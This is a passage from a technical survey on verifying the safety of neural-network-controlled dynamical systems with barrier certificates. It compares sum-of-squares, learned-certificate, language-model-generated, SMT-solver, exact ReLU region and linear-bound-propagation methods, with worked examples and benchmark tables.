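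Finding counterexamples can take even longer. A 12-variable system took 12 rounds and 2,169 seconds, and SynHbc spent 85% of that time looking for counterexamples. Finding the worst violation means minimising or maximising a polynomial over a set, which is generally a non-convex problem. Fixing B makes the check convex, but whenever a candidate fails, the search for a counterexample brings back some of the original difficulty.

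### A language model that writes certificates

SynHbc trains a new network for every system. In August 2026, Ren and Zhao published a method that instead trains one language model on many systems. The model takes the equations and the three sets as text and outputs a polynomial as a candidate certificate, which the convex test then checks. Ren and Zhao started from Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters, and trained it further on 100,000 systems paired with certificates.

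No such collection existed, so they built one backwards. In the sign convention used here, they pick a random polynomial B and define the system as

ẋ = ∇B + S·∇B,

where ∇B is the vector of slopes of B and S is a random skew-symmetric matrix, meaning that vᵀSv = 0 for every vector v. The first term moves the state uphill on B. The second moves it sideways, along the level sets of B, which makes the motion less predictable. The Lie derivative is then

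Ḃ = (∂B/∂x₁)² + … + (∂B/∂xₙ)²,

which is never negative. They put the initial set around the highest point of B and the unsafe set around a low point on the edge of the domain. Rescaling, shifting and reflecting the coordinates then turns each example into many more.

They tested the model on another 1,000 systems with two to five variables. The figures below are the percentage of systems solved, followed by the average running time in seconds.

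| Variables | Language model | PENBMI | FOSSIL 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6% (0.55) | 54.8% (1.27) | 95.2% (1.27) |
| 3 | 61.6% (1.05) | 38.8% (3.23) | 73.9% (4.07) |
| 4 | 50.8% (1.71) | 24.8% (38.3) | 41.7% (16.8) |
| 5 | 50.0% (3.98) | 27.2% (55.2) | 24.3% (35.0) |
| All | 61.0% (1.82) | 36.4% (24.5) | 58.7% (14.3) |

FOSSIL did better on systems with two or three variables, although Ren and Zhao's overall figure is slightly higher. With five variables, the language model solved about twice as many systems as either of the other methods. FOSSIL had ten attempts at each system, with different settings.

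The test systems came from the same generator as the training systems, with different random numbers. This favours the language model, which was trained on 100,000 problems of the same kind, while the competing methods were not. Ren and Zhao also applied the model to a three-variable system from the literature, and its certificate passed the test. This one success suggests that the model can work outside its training family, but does not indicate how often.

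The construction also makes the problems unusually easy for a method they left out. Since Ḃ is a sum of squares by design, every system built this way has a certificate with λ = 0. A convex search with λ fixed at zero therefore faces a derivative condition that it can always satisfy, provided it allows B a high enough degree. Such a search might solve most of the test set without any training. PENBMI could have found the same certificates by leaving λ at zero, yet it solved only 36.4% of the systems, another case where a local solver may do worse on a larger search space. (One sample entry that Ren and Zhao print cannot come from this construction, because some of its trajectories are closed loops and B would have to keep rising along them. So the data may include systems from other sources.)

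It is also unclear how many of the failures were due to incorrect proposals from the model. Ren and Zhao limited the multipliers to degree two, and some correct certificates may need multipliers of higher degree to pass the convex test. Each generated system comes with a known certificate, so they could measure how often the test rejects correct certificates by running it on the known ones.

General-purpose language models can attempt the same task without special training. *BarrierBench* (2025) gives a model the equations and sets and prompts it for both a certificate and a controller formula. The prompt also states that real actuators must be able to carry out the control. If the model produces a polynomial controller, there is no neural network to approximate.

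### Using the test on neural controllers

Zhao and colleagues, and Ren and Zhao, tested systems with fixed equations and no neural controllers. In *Neural Barrier Certificates Synthesis of NN-Controlled Continuous Systems via Counterexample-Guided Learning*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2024) applied the counterexample-guided loop to systems with neural controllers. They checked each learned candidate with three LMIs, one per barrier condition, instead of a logic solver.

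Even when B is learned, the test still needs a polynomial description of the controller, because Ḃ contains the controller's output. This description is either a polynomial with an error band or a set of polynomial inequalities on the network's units.

The error band adds little computation to the check. With twelve state variables, a quadratic certificate and a cubic closed loop, the largest matrix is the same size as for SynHbc's 13-variable system, whose checks took about 17 seconds each. Proving the error bound μ is still the harder task in twelve variables, and a learned certificate doesn't make it easier.

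Zhao and colleagues introduced NBCRL, the successor to SRLBC, in 2025. It also handles up to 12 variables and keeps the polynomial abstraction. It first trains a controller by reinforcement learning, encloses the network in a polynomial with an error band, and then learns a certificate for the result.

When no candidate passes, NBCRL adds the last failed candidate to the reward as a penalty and retrains the controller. SRLBC did something similar, but first adjusted the certificate so that it separated the initial set from the unsafe set. If NBCRL's failed candidate is negative on part of the initial set, the penalty may steer the controller towards a boundary that no valid certificate could have.

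The tool's public code, *NBCRL* (mxrush129), includes an example that allows up to ten controllers, with five rounds of certificate learning for each. The script substitutes the controller into the plant's equations as a formula in the state variables alone. The certificate would apply only to this formula, and not to the network, unless a later step accounts for the abstraction error.

### Linear programs and several certificates at once

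ISafeC, the method in *Incremental Synthesis of Safe Controller Guided by Learning-Enabled Barrier Certificates* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, FM 2026), checks candidate certificates with linear programming. Linear programs take much less computation to solve than LMIs of similar size, but the usual way of proving positivity with them is weaker.

That approach, which Zhang and colleagues also used, writes a polynomial as a combination of products of the constraints, with nonnegative coefficients. On the interval from −1 to 1, these are products of powers of 1 + x and 1 − x. Matching coefficients gives linear equations, and no matrix has to be positive semidefinite. The polynomial x² + 0.1 is a sum of squares, but this method needs products of degree 11 to prove that it is positive. No degree is high enough to prove that x² is nonnegative, because every product is positive at x = 0. To pass such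 a test, a certificate therefore needs wide margins, or the domain has to be cut into smaller pieces. The method also works only with polynomials, so a network still has to be described by polynomials.

Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Aided Safe Controller Synthesis with Formal Guarantees via Vector Barrier Certificates*, use several functions that protect one another. Consider the system

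ẋ₁ = −2x₁ + x₂, ẋ₂ = x₁ − 2x₂,

where both variables start nonnegative and neither may become negative. B₁ = x₁ is not a certificate by itself, because Ḃ₁ = x₂ on its boundary, and x₂ could be negative. With B₂ = x₂ alongside it, the proof goes through. As long as B₂ is nonnegative, B₁ cannot fall below zero, and the same holds with the roles reversed. In general, each Ḃᵢ must be at least a weighted sum of all the functions, in which the weights on the other functions are nonnegative.

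These weights multiply the unknown functions, so a direct search is again non-convex. Earlier work restricted the conditions to make them tractable. Zeng and colleagues keep the original conditions by learning the functions first and then verifying them. They use reinforcement learning to guide their choice of controller.

### The largest safe region, and what a failure means

SRLBC's verifier searches for the largest initial set that any certificate within its limits can cover. SynHbc and the method of Ren and Zhao instead take the initial set as given, and their test either passes or fails.

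Part of this loss is easy to repair once B is fixed. The bisection described earlier finds the largest starting disc that B covers and the largest abstraction error that B can tolerate.

However, bisection cannot find a better B, and another certificate of the same degree may cover a larger disc, as one did for the oscillator. Getting closer to the maximum would require proposing many candidates and keeping the best, or training the network to propose certificates that cover larger discs.

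A candidate that fails only the condition on the initial set still proves safety from the states where it is nonnegative. With three separate tests, a tool could detect this case and return a proof for part of the initial set, as SRLBC does, instead of discarding the candidate.

The loop can also get stuck on a correct candidate. If B meets all the conditions but proving this requires multipliers of higher degree than the test uses, the test fails and there are no counterexamples to add to the training data. More training won't help in that case, so the engineer should raise the multipliers' degree.

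A system may be safe even if no candidate passes, because training can miss a valid certificate. This happened in both of SynHbc's failures. It ran for an hour without success on one system with three variables and another with four, while PENBMI found quadratic certificates for them in 1.9 and 5.1 seconds. For systems this small, it makes sense to run a BMI solver alongside the learning loop, especially if the alternative is to retrain a controller that may already be safe.

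## Verifying the network itself, without a polynomial in its place

The proof for the oscillator still lacks a bound on the gap between the network and the printed cubic. Several methods need no such bound μ because they put the network's own formula into the derivative condition. Most of them also work for plants with sines or exponentials, which sums of squares cannot handle directly. However, they replace the convex test with a region-by-region search of the state space.

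### Guessing with a polynomial, checking with the network

*Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) presents an early version of this approach. It uses linear programming to fit a candidate certificate to simulated runs, then checks the certificate with a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula, in this case one about real numbers, has a solution. The method was tested on a car that a neural network steers along a path.

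Sha and colleagues generate candidate certificates from a polynomial approximation of the controller, then use SMT solvers to check which are real certificates. If the solver's formula contains the network itself, the proof doesn't depend on the polynomial, so a wrong error bound can lead to a candidate that fails the check but not to a false proof.

The remaining task can be much easier, as the certificate B₀ illustrates. At the point (0, −0.594) on the curve B₀ = 0, the Lie derivative is about 1.97 + 17.92k, where k is the network's output, so the condition there is only a lower bound, k > −0.110. It does not depend on what the network does away from the curve. At the cell width used earlier, the curve passes through fewer than 4,000 of the domain's 6.5 million cells.

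However, Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate report in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) that SMT solvers have difficulty with certificates from sum-of-squares programs. One possible reason is that a certificate's zero curve can lie very close to the unsafe set. The zero curve of B₀ passes less than 0.001 from the unsafe disc, so a solver has to examine very small regions to tell the two apart.

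### What a solver with a tolerance proves

The solver looks for a counterexample, which is a state that meets at least one of these descriptions:

- it lies in the initial set and B < 0
- it lies in the unsafe set and B ≥ 0
- it lies in the domain, B = 0 and Ḃ ≤ 0

If no such state exists, the solver returns "unsat", short for unsatisfiable, and B is a certificate.

When every function is a polynomial, the solver Z3 can decide the question exactly, though often slowly. Sigmoid units and sines need a solver such as dReal, which works with a user-set tolerance δ. dReal returns either "unsat", which is a proof, or "δ-sat", which means a version of the formula loosened by δ has a solution and so does not show that B is wrong.

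B₀ is below −0.01 on the whole unsafe disc, so it satisfies the condition there. With δ = 0.01, though, the loosened formula also admits states just outside the disc, including some on the curve B₀ = 0, so dReal may return "δ-sat". With δ = 0.0001 the loosened formula has no solution, so dReal must return "unsat". A certificate therefore needs a margin, as it did for sums of squares.

Solvers of this kind divide the domain into boxes and use interval arithmetic to bound each expression over a box. They discard a box if the bounds rule out a solution and otherwise split it. The bounds can be loose because interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as independent. For x − x² on the interval from 0 to 1, it gives a range from −1 to 1, while the true range is 0 to 0.25. Splitting the interval at ½ gives tighter ranges of −0.25 to 0.5 on the left half and −0.5 to 0.75 on the right.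 In a network, the same state variables enter every unit of the first layer, so the looseness builds up from layer to layer and the solver has to use smaller boxes.

The number of boxes then grows exponentially with the dimension of the state space. Even if the solver could quickly discard every box away from the boundary B = 0, it would still have to check the boxes along the boundary, which has one dimension less than the state space. With boxes a hundredth as wide as the domain, that leaves on the order of 100 boxes for two variables, 100 million for five, and 10²² for twelve.

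### Two networks trained for the solver

The tool nncontroller, by Zhao and colleagues, shapes both of its networks, the controller and the certificate, so that a solver can check them. In its published case studies, the controller has one hidden layer of five ReLU units. The certificate has ten units with a smoothed version of the ReLU function,

a(z) = z/2 + √(z²/4 + 0.0001),

which differs from ReLU by at most 0.01. A ReLU controller still gives each starting state exactly one trajectory, but the Lie derivative requires B to have a slope everywhere.

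The solver is iSAT3, which also works with intervals. To speed it up, Zhao and colleagues replace the smoothed function and its slope with straight-line pieces and account for the error. B needs extra margin to absorb this error, so they train with small tolerances first and raise them if the check fails. For a car following a path, the first pair of networks failed the check, but a pair trained with a required margin of 0.01 in the Lie derivative passed.

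Even a large Lie derivative can leave little margin for error. Suppose B has slopes (1, 0.05) at some state and the system moves with velocity (10, −100). Then Ḃ = 10 − 5 = 5, but an error of 0.1 in the second slope can change it to 10 − 15 = −5. Zhao and colleagues therefore add a penalty based on Ḃ divided by the lengths of both vectors. In this example that ratio is only 0.05, which reflects how small the margin is.

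The plants can contain non-polynomial terms, such as the sine in the car's equations and the tangent in those of a bicycle that the tool also balanced.

*Verifying Neural Network Controlled Systems Using Neural Networks* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents NetBC, which also uses a network as the certificate but relies on mixed-integer programming, a kind of optimisation in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. A ReLU unit is either on or off, so a 0-or-1 variable can represent its state. Once these variables are all fixed, the network is a linear function. Ren, Xue and colleagues object in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2026) that the method assigns ReLU a slope at zero, where it has none, which is not rigorous in a proof that trajectories stay inside a set.

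### Certificates made of flat pieces

The objection matters because a certificate can fail at a kink even when every flat piece around it looks fine. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, give an example with the system

ẋ₁ = x₁ + u, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂

and the candidate B = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, which a network with four ReLU units can represent. The set B ≥ 0 is a diamond. On each of its four sides, some input u keeps the state from crossing outwards. At the top corner (0, 1), however, ẋ₂ = 5 whatever the input, so the state leaves the diamond.

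When B is a ReLU network, it divides the state space into regions with flat faces and is linear inside each one. Zhang and colleagues find the regions that the boundary B = 0 crosses. In each of these regions, and wherever they meet, they check whether some permitted input keeps B from becoming negative, as a control barrier function requires.

This differs from proving that a given neural controller is safe. In a model of an aircraft avoiding a tree, dReal rejected the certificate for the original controller because Ḃ was −1.30 at one state near the boundary. Another control input at that state was safe, so the certificate passed the new check. An engineer can use the certificate to build a filter that replaces the controller's output with the nearest safe input whenever that output is unsafe. The proof covers the controller with its filter, and the controller alone may still be unsafe.

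The next table gives some of the results. "Regions" counts the linear regions that the method found along the boundary.

| System | Variables | Units in each hidden layer | Regions | Exact check | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 32 | 20 | 0.27 s | 1.27 s |
| Darboux | 2 | 64 | 47 | 2.02 s | over 3 hours |
| Darboux | 2 | 512, 512 | 1,150 | 620 s | over 3 hours |
| Aircraft | 3 | 64, 64 | 6,545 | 11,749 s | over 6 hours |
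| Spacecraft | 6 | 32, 32, 32 | 207,405 | 13,906 s | not applicable |
| Eight-variable test | 8 | 16 | 37 | 35 s | over 3 hours |

Zhang and colleagues report that dimension has the greatest effect on how much computation verification needs. The eight-variable case was quick to verify because a network with 16 hidden units has few regions. *SEEV* (2024) builds on this kind of check by feeding the verifier's counterexamples back into training.

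Ren and colleagues simplify the check for systems with a fixed closed loop. Let w be the slope vector of B in one region. They prove that the set B ≥ 0 is invariant exactly when

w·f(x) ≥ 0

at every boundary point of every region that the boundary properly crosses, including points on the region's edges. The inequality need not be strict, because they assume that f is locally Lipschitz and that B has no flat stretch at zero. At the top of the diamond, the two adjoining regions require −u − 5 ≥ 0 and u − 5 ≥ 0. No u meets both conditions, so the test correctly rejects the candidate.

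This method no longer needs to examine combinations of regions. If ten regions meet at a point, the earlier method may have to consider 1,023 combinations, while this one checks at most ten regions. The algorithm finds one region on the boundary by bisecting a line between an initial and an unsafe state, then moves from region to region across shared faces. In each region, a numerical optimiser looks for a point where w·f(x) is negative. If it finds one, the certificate is false. If it finds none and the plant is nonlinear, dReal must prove that no such point exists. The certificate is linear within a region, so dReal's formula no longer contains the certificate network, but f still contains the controller network if the closed loop includes one.

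On 24 candidate certificates for systems with two to six variables, the method verified 17 and showed that the other seven were false. The 2023 method verified only five, all with two variables, and those results depend on a solver finding the true optimum of non-convex problems. The older method was slightly faster in one case (198 seconds against 205), although Ren and colleagues write that theirs was consistently faster. The new method took over five hours on a six-variable system with a network that had a single layer of 20 units.

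The 2023 method did much better on its own six-variable spacecraft example. There, the verifier could choose among thrust inputs at every state, whereas Ren and colleagues fixed the motion in advance.

### Straight-line bounds through the network

Exact region-by-region checks work only for ReLU and similar activation functions. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, handle smooth units by enclosing each one between two straight lines. They prove the exponential condition with λ = −1, which is Ḃ + B ≥ 0, but only for states where B ≥ 0.

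A certificate with one unit shows the steps. Suppose a crosswind changes the lane-keeping car's motion to ẋ = 0.4 − x, so the car settles 0.4 metres from the centre. The offset x ranges from 0 to 1, the car starts between 0 and 0.5, and offsets of 0.6 or more are unsafe. Let B(x) = 0.5 − tanh x.

1. Bound the unit. On this interval tanh lies above its chord and below its tangent at the midpoint, so 0.762x ≤ tanh x ≤ 0.069 + 0.786x. B therefore lies between 0.431 − 0.786x and 0.5 − 0.762x.
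2. Bound the slope of the unit, s = 1 − tanh²x. It lies between 0.42 and 1 and is never less than 1 − 0.58x.
3. Bound the Lie derivative, Ḃ = s·g with g = x − 0.4. Here g lies between −0.4 and 0.6, so (s − 0.42)(g + 0.4) ≥ 0 and (1 − s)(0.6 − g) ≥ 0. Multiplying out gives two lower bounds on s·g that contain no products. Their average, combined with the bound on s, gives Ḃ ≥ 0.652x − 0.4.
4. Add the lower bounds on Ḃ and B, which gives Ḃ + B ≥ 0.031 − 0.134x.

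The last bound is negative beyond x = 0.23, but according to step 1, B could be nonnegative as far as 0.66. The test is inconclusive, although the certificate is valid. Splitting the interval at 0.5 and repeating the steps settles the matter:

- From 0 to 0.5, Ḃ + B ≥ 0.083 + 0.017x, which is positive throughout.
- From 0.5 to 1, Ḃ + B ≥ 0.215 − 0.250x, which is positive up to 0.86, while the new upper bound on B is negative from 0.57 onwards.

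The new bounds on B also show that it is positive on the initial set and negative on the unsafe set.

With more layers, the lines pass forward through each weighted sum. A lower bound uses the lower line of every unit with a positive weight and the upper line of every unit with a negative weight. By the chain rule, the slope of B is a product of the layers' slopes, and step 3, a McCormick relaxation, bounds each product. Vertovec and colleagues approximate the plant with a first-order Taylor expansion and bound the remainder, so the plant's equations can include sines and exponentials. They divide the domain into triangles, or their higher-dimensional counterparts, and split any where the bounds are inconclusive along its longest edge. Reversing the bounds can also prove that a candidate is wrong.

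The tests covered six tanh networks on systems with two to four variables. One system was Prajna and Jadbabaie's original oscillator with an L-shaped obstacle added. The new method verified all six networks. On the two that dReal also verified, it took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, compared with 635 and 1,820 for dReal. The largest network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, took 145 seconds, and dReal timed out on it. Some of the speed probably comes from the graphics card, which processes many triangles at once.

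The networks with two layers of 64 units took between 1.7 and 2,147 seconds to verify, and the slowest needed three million regions. The system can therefore affect verification time far more than the size of the network does.

None of the six systems has a neural controller. Vertovec and colleagues note that the same technique can bound a network that forms part of the plant's equations, so it could also bound a controller. The bound on the Lie derivative would then be looser, because it would include the error from bounding a second network. The computation would also need to account for rounding errors, as sum-of-squares checks must.

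### Reachable sets over a bounded time

If the task ends after a known time, such as a parking manoeuvre, a barrier certificate may be unnecessary. Reachable sets can instead be computed with ReachNN, described earlier, or with a later tool, POLAR, which passes polynomial enclosures through the network layer by layer. The polynomials only have to be accurate near the states reachable at each control step, so no single enclosure has to cover the whole domain. But the errors can accumulate from step to step, and Zhao and colleagues warn that they may grow explosively. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* presents DeepNNC, a tool intended to limit this growth by optimising over the network's outputs using Lipschitz constants, and demonstrates it on an adaptive cruise control.

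### When to check the network directly

For systems with two or three variables, checking the network directly is usually better than polynomial abstraction. It also avoids approximating a plant that contains sines or exponentials. A direct check can use small regions where the network is steep or the certificate has little margin, and large regions elsewhere. Polynomial abstraction needs either one error bound that holds everywhere or a separate polynomial for each piece of the domain.

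Learned certificates can also represent shapes that would require a high-degree polynomial. According to Vertovec and colleagues, earlier work reported that the Darboux system has no LMI-based certificate of degree below six. A small ReLU network is enough to certify this system, and the exact check takes less than a second.

Piece-by-piece checks work well for small ReLU certificate networks with up to about six variables. They work especially well if the plant is linear, because each region then requires only a linear program. Smooth networks need linear bounds, which Vertovec and colleagues tested only on systems with up to four variables.

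Beyond that range, sums of squares have the advantage for polynomial plants with fixed equations. SynHbc verified such a system with 23 variables, because its matrices grow much more slowly than the number of regions. A neural controller removes much of this advantage, because the method still requires a proof of μ over the whole domain.

In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, dReal failed to check a certificate with two layers of 16 ReLU units within three hours, for a system with two variables. Vertovec and colleagues report that dReal verified two certificates, each with two layers of 64 tanh units, in 11 and 30 minutes. The two papers used different systems, training methods and types of unit, so their times are only roughly comparable.

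The two approaches can also be combined. A sum-of-squares search has already found B₀ for the oscillator, and the network has only 40 hidden units. Linear bounds on the network's output near the curve B₀ = 0 could determine whether the derivative condition holds for the trained controller, without relying on the cubic or the unproved bound of 0.05.
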